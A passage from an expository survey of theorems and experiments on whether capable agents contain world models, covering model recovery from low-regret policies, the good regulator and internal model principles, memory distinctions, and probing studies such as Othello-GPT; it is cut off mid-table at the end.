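where M(s′, g) is the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of going on from there. Every goal g gives one equation in the same unknown probabilities. With as many suitably independent goals as states, the equations have a single solution. One goal is almost always enough if the environment has no randomness.

Letcher and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated two-jointed robot arm, using only four goals, all fingertip positions. The agents' Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted transition model had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal at reaching a target speed, which the original agent had never practised. Agents that performed better also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between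 performance and model error. This is good evidence that model-free training can produce a transition model, but it applies only to agents that store Q-values, and finding the model requires access to their internals.

### Random policies, hidden states and simpler goals

The 2025 theorem covers deterministic policies in fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to stochastic policies and partially observed environments.

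A random policy can hedge. A courier who tosses a coin to decide whether to ride or ring gets at least half the best possible success rate on every one of the examiner's goals, whatever the drawbridge does. Her regret is at most 0.5 and her choices carry no information. Cifuentes therefore requires δ < 1/2. The examiner must now know how likely she is to ride or ring, and looks for the last k at which she rings at least as often as she rides. With n tries, which means a depth of 2n + 1, the error is at most

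√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For the drawbridge with 100 tries, this gives 0.074 at δ = 0.1, compared with 0.048 for a deterministic policy, and 0.109 at δ = 0.4, compared with 0.059. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but the error still falls as 1/√n, so a competent policy must contain the information even if it acts randomly.

Cifuentes then proves that the same bound holds when the policy sees only observations that depend, perhaps randomly, on the true state. It holds even when the observation is the same everywhere, so that the agent never knows where it is, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the foot of the drawbridge and ride forward, and will do so a hundred times if it wanders long enough. Wandering is therefore an optimal way to carry out either option, although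 the agent may never find out that it has succeeded. The agent needs its knowledge of the drawbridge only for its first move.

Wentworth asks for a framework with hidden state. This theorem has hidden state, but it doesn't require the agent to find its way in a hidden world. The blind agent must know the probabilities of events it cannot detect, but it need not keep track of where it is. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of true states. If the goals concerned observations instead, an agent to which every state looked alike could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of how observations follow one another. They assume that the environment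 can restart, so that an examiner can recreate the same history and repeat a question. Nayebi's theorems deal with hidden states more directly, and concern the distinctions that a policy's memory must keep.

The third extension simplifies the goals. In the formal notation, "at most 30 crossings in 100 tries" lists every order in which the successes and failures can come. The two options together contain 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰. Cifuentes uses goals that contain only two sequences, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. The best chances of achieving them are Pʳ and (1 − P)ˢ. If the alternative is 100 refusals in a row, an optimal courier at the drawbridge prefers r crossings in a row for r up to 29 and the refusals from r = 30 on. This switch puts P between 0.297 and 0.302. The error in the estimate of P shrinks like (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n. To achieve this, an optimal policy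 has to handle goals of depth 2n + 1, and one with δ < 1/2 has to handle depth 6n + 1.

The simpler goals make it impractical to measure a courier's regret by trial. On the original goals, the best policy always succeeds at least half the time, so an examiner could measure regret by letting the courier try. By contrast, a simpler goal such as 100 refusals in a row has about a 3 in 10¹⁶ chance of success, and no trial could show whether a courier comes within 10% of the best possible success rate on it. The theorem needs fewer and shorter goals, but an examiner could check its premise only by calculation, which requires already knowing the transition probabilities.

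### Models of part of the world

No real policy does well on every goal, so some researchers have looked for theorems with weaker conclusions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves one about *partial* world models, which predict the outcomes of only some actions in some states. The theorem is restricted to *affordances*, which are pairs of state and action in which the action does roughly what the agent intends. "Pick up the block" is an affordance when a robot's gripper is next to the block, but not when the robot is across the room and can't reach it.

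Their policy is deterministic and may break its regret bound now and then. Let ζ be the bound, measured here as a plain difference between success probabilities, and let q be the chance that the policy exceeds it on a randomly drawn task of depth n. Then, for every affordance,

Pr( |P̂ − P| ≥ φ + x ) ≤ ρⁿˣ / (1 − ρ), with φ = ½√( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√( q(1 − q) ),

for any x > 0. With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, φ is about 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is at most about 3%. With q = 0.2 the same calculation gives a number greater than 1, which is no information, and one has to accept a larger x to learn anything. At q = 1/2 the bound fails entirely.

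The proof assumes that failing one task makes the policy no more likely to fail another. This is hard to believe if the policy has gaps in its knowledge. A courier who is wrong about the drawbridge will probably misjudge many of the examiner's questions about it, and the estimate comes from those questions. Khetarpal and colleagues also ran experiments in which a simulated robot rearranged blocks and a language model predicted the results of its actions. When the search covered only the afforded actions, it found a rewarding arrangement of three blocks after 2.75 simulations on average. Searching over all actions found none in four simulations. This supports using partial models in planning but doesn't test the theorem, because the language model was used as a world model from the start.

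Lu and colleagues work with one transition at a time. They ask about goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone, and compare "exactly r successes" with "exactly r + 1". If the policy's regret on these goals is at most δ < 1/2, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For n = 100, P = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.007. With δ = 0.1 it is about 0.03, and most of that remains however large n becomes, because the second term doesn't depend on n. The method also needs a trusted value of P, from a simulator or logged data, to check the policy's choices against. It can therefore test whether a policy has a known fact right, but it can't replace the procedure for discovering unknown ones.

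Another of their theorems shows why an outside check is needed. If a policy does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same policy does well on all of them. An observer who assumed that the policy was competent could attribute the false model to it. Lu and colleagues illustrated the audit in a maze with 625 squares. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the audit, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had not passed, it often got stuck going in circles.

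### Is this containment?

Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* does not accept results that show only behavioural equivalence, and this objection can be raised against all the theorems about recovering a world model from choices. If policies A, B, C and D from the four-room example were extended to pursue long sequences of goals and the policies still acted alike, the recovery procedure would return the same transition model for each.

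The lookup table is the awkward case. Suppose a table lists the best opening move for each of the examiner's questions, along with whatever it needs to carry the choice out. For the drawbridge, it lists "ring" thirty times, for k = 0 to 29, and "ride" from then on, so the number of "ring" entries gives the probability 0.3. Covering 20 states and 5 actions takes about 200,000 such entries to express 2,000 probabilities, but anyone can read them off by counting. In this sense the table contains a transition model. The model is there because whoever filled in the table knew the probabilities, and nothing in the table uses them to work out a new plan.

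Richens and colleagues have a good answer to one form of the objection. Coherence theorems also assign a world model to a policy based on its choices, but that model need not be true. Even a policy that acts entirely at random can be assigned beliefs and preferences that make sense of its choices. Richens and colleagues' theorem recovers the environment's actual probabilities, and a random policy would not meet its premise. The observer also does not supply the model, unlike in the cases of the bare log and the freely chosen map f. The information about the transitions must come from the policy, because the algorithm is the same for every policy and environment and its only source of that information is the policy's choices.

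They also reply that a policy's actions are a function of its activations, so the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model. This goes too far if it refers to the activations in a single run. When the examiner asks about k = 40, the courier's brain only has to settle whether more than 40 crossings are more likely than not. It takes about a hundred such answers to work out the number 0.3. The argument shows that the information is in the policy as a whole, for example in a network's weights or a table's rows, which determine its answers to all the questions. It doesn't show that the policy represents the number whenever it acts, or ever represents it in one place.

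Richens and colleagues concede part of this. They say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the policy uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. They also accept that their method can underestimate an agent that has a good model but plans badly, and that a probe of its activations might succeed there. But they argue that when a probe finds a model, it is unclear whether the model is in the agent or in the trained probe. They suspect that tests that intervene on the agent's internals are circular.

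They offer a variant that comes closer to the agent's own beliefs. It assumes that the policy does well according to the agent's model, rather than in the real environment. The same proof works, and the algorithm returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which is the point in dispute.

A world model can be recoverable from an agent's behaviour without being stored in its memory. A commenter on Wentworth's post illustrated this with an agent that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly draws a batch of possible world models at random. It scores each model by how well it fits the observations, adjusts the plan a little to suit each one in proportion to its score, and then discards the models. In the long run, the agent should settle on the same plan as one that first works out what the world is probably like and then plans, though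 it will usually need more computation. If it performs well enough on enough goals, the examiner can recover a transition model from its choices, but a search of its memory would never find a model of its overall view of the world. The commenter thought the interesting thing to prove would be that the most efficient version of such an agent has to keep its modelling and planning separate.

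## What must a policy's memory keep apart?

The courier passes the north bridge on Monday and Tuesday mornings and finds it open the first day and shut the second. At noon on both days she is at the church with a parcel for the far bank, and the view from there is the same. If her memory is also in the same state on both days, she will choose her route in the same way, and on one of them she will probably choose badly.

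This suggests a definition of containment that applies to a policy's internals, whereas recovery from behaviour finds a model only in the policy as a whole. A policy contains a world model to the extent that M(h) and M(h′), its memory states after histories h and h′, differ when those histories call for different predictions. It doesn't matter which states these are or where in the policy they are stored. Several theorems are meant to show that a policy can succeed only if its memory keeps such histories apart.

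### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, study a *regulator*, which is a policy that responds once to the state of some system. The state S comes up at random with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds with R, and the two together determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). For a thermostat, S is the weather, R is the heating level and Z is the temperature of the room. A regulator is *optimal* if it makes the entropy of the outcome,

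H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)),

as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response R to a given state S. If a regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂ in the same state, it could lower the entropy of its outcomes by always producing whichever is likelier overall, because that makes the distribution more uneven. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It may still choose randomly between responses that lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin between two outcomes in one of the states gets z₁ with probability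 5/6 and z₃ with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If it always chooses z₁ in that state, it gets z₁ every time and the entropy is zero.

In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator counts as a model of a system if its action is a function of the system's state. Even a constant action qualifies, so the theorem is a weak basis for their conclusions that designers of regulators have to make models and that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest optimal regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. It counts as a model of the hole's location but carries no information about it. The theorem's measure of success, low entropy of outcomes, is also poor, since a thermostat that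 reliably heats a room to 350°F achieves it.

John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator counts as a model even if it merely copies the system's state S. Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes the regulator sees the whole state when it responds, so the regulator never has to remember anything.

### A memory that must serve several tasks

Wentworth's repair begins with a regulator that sees only some evidence X about the state S and maximizes expected utility. The *posterior* is the probability distribution over S given that evidence. Two pieces of evidence with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. Wentworth was not sure that this also held for minimizing entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later gave a version for entropy and imperfect knowledge.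 So far, the argument shows only that the regulator behaves as if it works out the posterior.

Wentworth then puts a gap in time between the evidence and the decision. The policy sees X and stores something about it in a memory M. Later it sees Y, which determines the task, and it acts on M and Y alone. The theorem has four conditions:

- The policy acts optimally.
- The evidence arrives before the task, so the policy has to store it.
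- The memory holds as little information as optimal action allows.
- The tasks vary enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task calls for different actions.

Under these conditions, M(x) = M(x′) exactly when x and x′ give the same posterior.

Suppose the courier sees the approach to the north bridge in the morning and gets a parcel for the far bank in the afternoon. Riding to the bridge gets her there on time only if it is open. A detour gets her there on time with probability 0.5 if the parcel is urgent and 0.75 if it is ordinary.

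| What she sees in the morning | Chance that the bridge is open | Best route, urgent parcel | Best route, ordinary parcel | Memory state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No queue | 0.9 | bridge | bridge | 1 |
| Short queue | 0.6 | bridge | detour | 2 |
| Long queue | 0.2 | detour | detour | 3 |
| Red flag | 0.2 | detour | detour | 3 |

If every parcel were urgent, she would need only two memory states, for "bridge" and "detour". With ordinary parcels, she must also distinguish a short queue from no queue, because 0.75 lies between 0.6 and 0.9. She never needs to distinguish a long queue from a red flag, so a minimal memory merges them. This leaves three memory states, one for each possible posterior.

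The match holds only up to a change of labels, so her memory could hold the words "red", "amber" and "green" and not the number 0.9. We can tell what the labels mean only from how she uses them.

The proof uses optimality to show that the memory determines the posterior, and minimality to show that the memory holds nothing more. If the courier also remembers the colour of every car in the queue, her memory is not minimal, but it still determines the posterior. Suppose instead that she merges "no queue" with "short queue" and takes the bridge after either. When she has an ordinary parcel after a short queue, she is then on time 60% of the time instead of 75%, and she otherwise chooses perfectly. If all eight combinations of sight and parcel are equally likely, her average regret is 2.5%. Although she is nearly optimal, the theorem implies nothing about her memory, because it assumes exact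 optimality.

### Keeping in step with the environment

The state in Wentworth's theorem does not change between the evidence and the decision. The *internal model principle*, a family of results in control theory dating from the 1970s, concerns controllers that have to keep up with a changing environment. *The Internal Model Principle* explains an abstract version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham, which makes three assumptions. First, the environment and the controller change together by a fixed, deterministic rule and stay within a set of good states. Second, within that set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, because its only input is an error signal, which is zero there. Third, an observer who watched the controller's states for long enough could work out the joint state in which the two systems started. It follows that each joint state in the set has its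 own controller state, and that the controller's states change in step with the joint states, forming an exact commuting square.

The conclusion is strong, but a system can easily satisfy it by accident. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* points out that two accurate clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton model each other in this sense, although a hammer blow to one would leave the other unchanged. The same post retells Thobani's example of a radioactive rock on a shore where high and low waves alternate every hour. The first wave either throws the rock high up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and the rock stays where it lands. Its position shows which kind of wave came first, and its decay shows whether an even or odd number of hours has passed, so its state matches the waves for ever. Thobani concludes that a model must also make predictions that an agent can use to guide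 its behaviour. The principle has other limits. A controller that runs on its own cannot stay in step with an environment that has any randomness, and the match covers only the good states, so it does not show how a policy gets out of bad ones.

Virgo and colleagues, whose theorem applies even to a doorstop, drop the condition that the controller runs on its own. They start from a set K of joint states that the system never leaves and that are all good. The belief they attribute to a policy in memory state x is

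ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in K },

the set of environment states that can occur together with x. This links beliefs directly to memory states, but one belief for all of them is enough for the theorem. To show that a policy needs many, we need tasks that penalize it for merging histories, as the ordinary parcels do to the courier.

### From regret to wrong bets

Nayebi uses tasks of this kind and replaces exact optimality with a bound on average regret. The argument rests on a fact about choices between two options. Suppose the better option succeeds with probability u and the worse one with probability v, and the policy chooses the worse one with probability w. It then succeeds with probability u − w(u − v), so its regret is δ = w(u − v)/u. Rearranging gives

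w = δ ÷ ((u − v)/u),

which means that the probability of the wrong choice equals the regret divided by the relative gap between the options. If the options succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the relative gap is 0.75, and a regret of 0.06 means that the policy chooses wrongly 8% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, a policy that always chooses wrongly has a regret of only 0.04. Low regret therefore limits mistakes only on choices that are not close.

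In a bet on whether something will happen, the two sides' probabilities of winning add up to 1. If the better side wins with probability at least ½ + γ, the relative gap between them is at least c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), which is 0.75 for γ = 0.3.

Nayebi first applies this to the examiner's questions about the drawbridge. The environment is as in Richens and colleagues' theorem, except that actions must also make a difference. The policy may act randomly. Its regret has to be at most δ̄ only on average, over all combinations of state, action, next state and threshold k. The examiner adds up the probabilities with which it bets on "more than k" successes in n tries, subtracts a half and divides by n. The average error of the resulting transition model satisfies

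average |P̂ − P| ≤ t/√n + δ̄/c(γ) + O(1/n), with t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)),

for any γ between 0 and ½. The first term allows for thresholds at which the bets are close, and the second for wrong bets at the others. With n = 10,000 tries, δ̄ = 0.01 and γ = 0.25, they add up to about 0.032. However large n becomes, the bound never falls below δ̄.

Unlike Richens and colleagues' bound, Nayebi's tolerates complete failure on some goals because it depends on average regret. But a policy can ignore the transition probabilities and still have low average regret. Consider a courier who always bets on "at most k", as if no transition ever happened. She is wrong only at thresholds below about nP. The probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so in a town with 20 states they average 1/20, and her average regret is at most about 0.05. In a town with 1,000 states, it is at most about 0.001.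 The bound is therefore informative only if the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states.

Even a perfect transition model leaves some causal questions open. Suppose a lamp is on each night with probability ½ whether or not the courier presses a button. The button may have no effect, or it may flip the lamp's randomly chosen state. Nayebi uses an example of this form to show that the transition probabilities are the same in both cases, although only in the second would the lamp have been in the opposite state if the courier had acted differently.

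### What the memory cannot merge

In a partially observed environment, the policy needs memory. Each of Nayebi's tests for this case consists of a fixed sequence of actions and an event, such as riding north from the church and finding the bridge open. After history h, the event has probability p(h). The policy bets for or against the event, and the environment then carries out the actions. The bet can depend on the history only through the memory state M(h).

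Consider pairs of histories that end with the same observation. A test separates a pair, with margin γ, if the event has probability at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. Draw a pair and a test at random, and let q be the probability that the test separates the pair although the memory has merged it. Then the policy's regret, averaged over the pairs and tests, is at least

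q · c(γ)/2.

To prove this, suppose the memory is the same after both histories. Then the probability b of betting for the event is also the same. The policy is wrong with probability 1 − b after the first history and b after the second. These add up to 1, so averaged over the two histories the policy bets wrongly half the time, and each wrong bet loses at least c(γ).

Suppose the bridge is open at noon with probability 0.8 given what the courier saw on Monday morning, and 0.2 given what she saw on Tuesday morning. If her memory merges the two mornings, her average regret on this bet is at least 0.375, even if she chooses by tossing a coin. If her measured regret over all pairs and tests is 0.01, then q is at most 2 × 0.01/0.75, or about 2.7%. A small increase in regret therefore allows only a small increase in merging, whereas Wentworth's theorem requires an optimal policy.

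The theorem does not prevent a policy from merging histories after which the bridge is open with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, since the best bet is the same after both. Nayebi proves that this is a limit of the bets themselves. There are pairs of environments in which the best bet on every test is the same although the probabilities differ, so even a perfect bettor's choices don't reveal them. The remedy is to let the policy choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries for each test and average regret δ̄, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

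2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

For K = 10 and δ̄ = 0.01 this is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15. The courier's detours also act as lotteries, with chances of 0.5 and 0.75. If the probabilities after each step are also a fixed linear function of the current ones, the same method approximately recovers that function. This gives a model of how observations follow one another, but not of the hidden states behind them.

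### Modules and shared distinctions

Nayebi also gives a bound for tests that fall into separate blocks, such as questions about bridges and questions about shops. If block i makes up a share pᵢ of the tests, the probability of drawing a merged pair and a test that separates it within that block is at most 2δ̄/(pᵢ c(γ)). With δ̄ = 0.01 and γ = 0.3, the bound is about 5% for a block that makes up half of the tests and 53% for one that makes up a twentieth. A policy with low average regret can therefore still merge many pairs that rare kinds of question would separate.

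Nayebi calls this result *informational modularity*, but it does not imply that the policy has separate modules. A memory that mixes its information about bridges and shops into a single code satisfies the bound as long as no distinction is lost. A related result covers hidden conditions, such as whether it is market day, that reverse the best answer to a question. The memory has to register such a condition wherever it matters. Nayebi compares these conditions to moods, which influence many decisions at once, but makes no claim about conscious experience.

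The last result compares the memories of two different policies. Each history has a list of which tests have a confident yes as the best bet, which have a confident no, and which have neither, with γ as the standard of confidence. Nayebi assumes that both policies face the same distribution of histories and tests, and that the regret of each approaches zero. Each memory must also be minimal, meaning that histories with the same list always lead to the same memory state. Whenever two histories have different lists, some test must get a confident yes after one and a confident no after the other. Under these assumptions, the two memories make exactly the same distinctions, so the states of either can be translated into those of the other, just as one courier's "red, amber, green" can be translated into another's "1, 2, 3".

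Nayebi suggests that results like this may help explain why networks trained on general tasks come to resemble one another, and even brains. But the assumptions are demanding. The condition on tests fails if two histories differ only in that one supports a confident answer and the other leaves the answer uncertain. The result also depends on minimality, which trained networks have no obvious reason to satisfy. Without it, one courier could remember the colour of every car and the other none.

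### Too much memory, and memory that nothing uses

This is the first notion so far that both applies to a policy's internals and tolerates error. Its premise is also easier to meet than a worst-case limit on regret. But in a partially observed environment, meeting this premise already requires the policy to predict well. Nayebi's policy states its bet and the environment carries out the actions, so the tests measure how well it forecasts. Nayebi argues that this loses nothing, because any agent can privately commit to one of two plans before it acts. Even so, knowing only that a courier delivers parcels on time isn't enough to conclude that she would win such bets. Nayebi also accepts that no theorem can show that a policy must distinguish situations its tasks never test.

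The distinctions in a policy's memory are mostly about the present state of the environment. A policy that can see the whole state needs no memory of the past, however accurately it encodes the transition probabilities. Those probabilities are encoded in the policy as a whole, so comparing memory states would not reveal them.

The most serious weakness is that a memory can pass the test by keeping too much. A log of every observation never merges two histories, so it meets any requirement to keep them apart. The courier could write down everything she sees in a notebook without working out what it implies about the bridge. An untrained transformer also passes, since it almost surely keeps different inputs apart, although it can't predict anything. Requiring the memory to keep apart only the histories it must would exclude the notebook and the untrained network, but it would also exclude most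 systems that have a model, because they store irrelevant information too.

In the four-room example, suppose the lamps go out before the robot sets off, so it has to remember them. Policies A, B, C and D each have a different memory state for each of the four rooms, and all four pass. A fifth policy that remembered only X₁ would fail because it would merge the front and back rooms of each wing. Its average regret would be one half when asked whether the goal is at the front. B passes as A does because it makes no difference whether a policy stores X₂ or X₁ XOR X₂. This is an advantage over a definition that can only read stored bits directly.

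C passes for a worse reason. Nayebi requires the policy's choices to be a function of the memory M, and C's route is a function of its two stored bits only because the bits match the lamps, which also determine the route. D passes too, since the number of the chosen row differs for each room, although D has no floor plan and works out no route.

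## Does a simple decoder show that the model is inside?

A log of every observation distinguishes all histories, but a stricter notion of containment also requires the state of the environment to be easy to read off the internals. Experimenters test this with a *decoder* (usually called a *probe* by people who study trained networks), a function fitted to read a variable off the internals.

### Fitting and scoring a decoder

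Suppose a neuroscientist could record 500 neurons in the courier's brain while she rides. For thousands of moments, the scientist notes the recording x, a list of 500 numbers, and whether the bridge was open. The scientist uses four fifths of these pairs to fit a function that predicts from x whether the bridge was open, and tests it on the remaining fifth.

The most common choice is a linear decoder. It gives each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear decoder puts a small neural network in between:

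linear: p = softmax(Wx); nonlinear: p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

W, W₁ and W₂ are the fitted weights, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For a quantity such as a position, researchers usually report R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the quantity. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average.

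A decoder's score means little without a comparison. If the bridge is open nine days out of ten, a decoder that always answers "open" is right 90% of the time. Researchers also compare the score with that of the same kind of decoder fitted to an untrained network, because even random weights pass on some information about the input.

### From decoders to a definition

Li and colleagues turn this practice into a definition. For a world in state w, let α(w) be the input that the network receives, and let f₁ be the layers that turn the input into internals. The internals contain a world model if there are maps g and φ such that

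g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w, to a good approximation.

The decoder g maps the internals to a model state, and φ maps the world directly to the model state. The researcher must restrict both to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. An unrestricted g could do all the modelling itself, as with the bare log. If φ were unrestricted, one could choose any g, however meaningless, and define φ to match its output.

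It is often hard to say what counts as a simple φ, because nobody can write down the living room or the town as a mathematical object. Li and colleagues suggest allowing any description that a person can understand. One of their examples is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron's activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here g reads that neuron's activation, and φ is a human reader's judgement of the review.

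The definition covers only representations of the present state. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network can satisfy the definition without having a transition model.

### "Learned" and "emergent"

A world model is *learned* if no function as simple as the decoder can compute it directly from the input, meaning that no h in the corresponding simple class satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)). If such an h exists, the model was already in the input, and finding it in the internals shows only that the network preserved it.

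Word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, have directions that correspond to gender or to the relation between a country and its capital. But a table of how often each pair of words appears close together already has roughly this structure, and a linear map can extract it. Li and colleagues therefore argue that finding latitudes and longitudes in a language model's activations is not enough to show that the model learned geography.

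Their other example is a theorem by Floris Takens. Suppose n numbers describe a system's state, and we observe only one quantity over time. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. A pendulum has a position and a speed, so n = 2, and five readings of its angle are enough. A network that predicts the pendulum's next angle may represent its full state, but a list of the last five inputs does too.

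A world model is *emergent* if a simple decoder can read it from the network's internals but no equally simple function can read it from the output. If a network is trained to judge whether reviews are favourable, finding that judgement in its internals is unsurprising. Finding it in a network trained only to predict characters is more interesting, because that network wasn't trained to output the judgement.

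Inputs, internals and outputs can differ greatly in size, so it isn't always clear whether two decoders are "equally simple". Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function that produces internals of the same size. If no simple decoder does as well on the random internals, the trained layers have probably done something non-trivial.

### The Othello network

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played so far and had to predict the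 next one.

Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that start with it. That copy still made an illegal prediction only 0.02% of the time.

They then fitted a decoder for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. In the best layer, linear decoders were wrong 20.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for an untrained network. Nonlinear decoders were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

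Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted linear decoders to the same network using the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". The error fell from about 25% to 0.4%.

The change of labels matters because Black and White alternate. A black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones, so a disc's colour is the XOR of whether it is mine and whether the turn is odd, which a linear decoder can't compute. The network didn't need to store the colour, since legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is.

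The network was the same in 2022 and 2023, and both codings describe the same board in terms any player understands. Under a definition that allows only linear decoders, whether the network contains a model of the board therefore depends on the choice of φ. Failure with one coding is weak evidence that a model is absent, because another coding may succeed.

Later studies have supported the positive result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear decoder worked even for a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation with seven families of language model and reported more direct evidence that the models learn a representation of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained single networks on several variants of the game, and linear decoders could recover the board for each variant, though less accurately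 than in networks trained on one game.

The evidence is weaker for networks trained on championship games, which are far fewer than random games. The best nonlinear decoder from 2022 misread 9.4% of squares in such a network. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Keyon Vafa and others, in which a championship-trained network accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, although both openings led to the same board. Cao and colleagues studied the network trained on random games and found that linear decoders can tell whether a move was legal and, if not, whether the player chose an occupied square, trapped nothing or moved out of turn. This is information about the rules as well as the present board, but the network learned to predict legality, so the finding is a weaker example of emergence than the board representation.

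### Did the decoder do the work?

A powerful decoder may learn the task itself and use the internals only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained decoders on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained decoders on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A decoder can do well on the control task only by memorizing each word's label. They defined a decoder's *selectivity* as its accuracy on part-of-speech labeling minus its accuracy on the control task.

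| Decoder | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear decoder could learn an arbitrary label for almost every word, so its high score on real grammar is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear decoder was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score well because word identity is easier to read there.

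*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task differs in kind from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is simply to memorize the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which a control task gave a misleading answer. Its decoding method scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the internals. A decoder that has to memorize needs many bits, so the score accounts for the decoder's complexity.

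Restricting decoders to linear ones doesn't solve the problem either. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses a classical theorem to show that a linear decoder can recover almost any smooth variable from a random network if the network is wide enough. In the paper's simulation, where the state was two numbers, a linear decoder already scored near 1 on an untrained network with about 100 hidden units. So if a theorem concludes only that a linear decoder can read the state off a network's internals, its conclusion is also true of some networks that have learned nothing.

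One stricter definition requires the state to account for most of the variation in the network's internals. One can test this by predicting the internals from the state, the reverse of what a decoder does. With 1,024 hidden units, this reverse R² was about 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for the random network. The forward R², for predicting the state from the internals, was about 1 in all three cases. Six pretrained vision networks fell between the random case and the ideal.

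The stricter test is too narrow as a general definition of containment. Like the requirement of a minimal memory, it excludes a courier whose brain holds much besides a map of the town. Kutluozen and colleagues say that a low score rules out only their strict kind of linear model, and that a faithful but curved representation would also score low.

### Did the input do the work?

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives a graded version of the "learned" condition. The *floor* is the best score a decoder can reach from some simple summary of the input, and the *ceiling* is the best score possible from the full input. The result to report is the share of the gap that the internals recover:

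U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, the summary records who placed a disc on each square and when, but leaves out later changes of colour. The ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board.

| Coding of the squares | Decoder | Floor | Score | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
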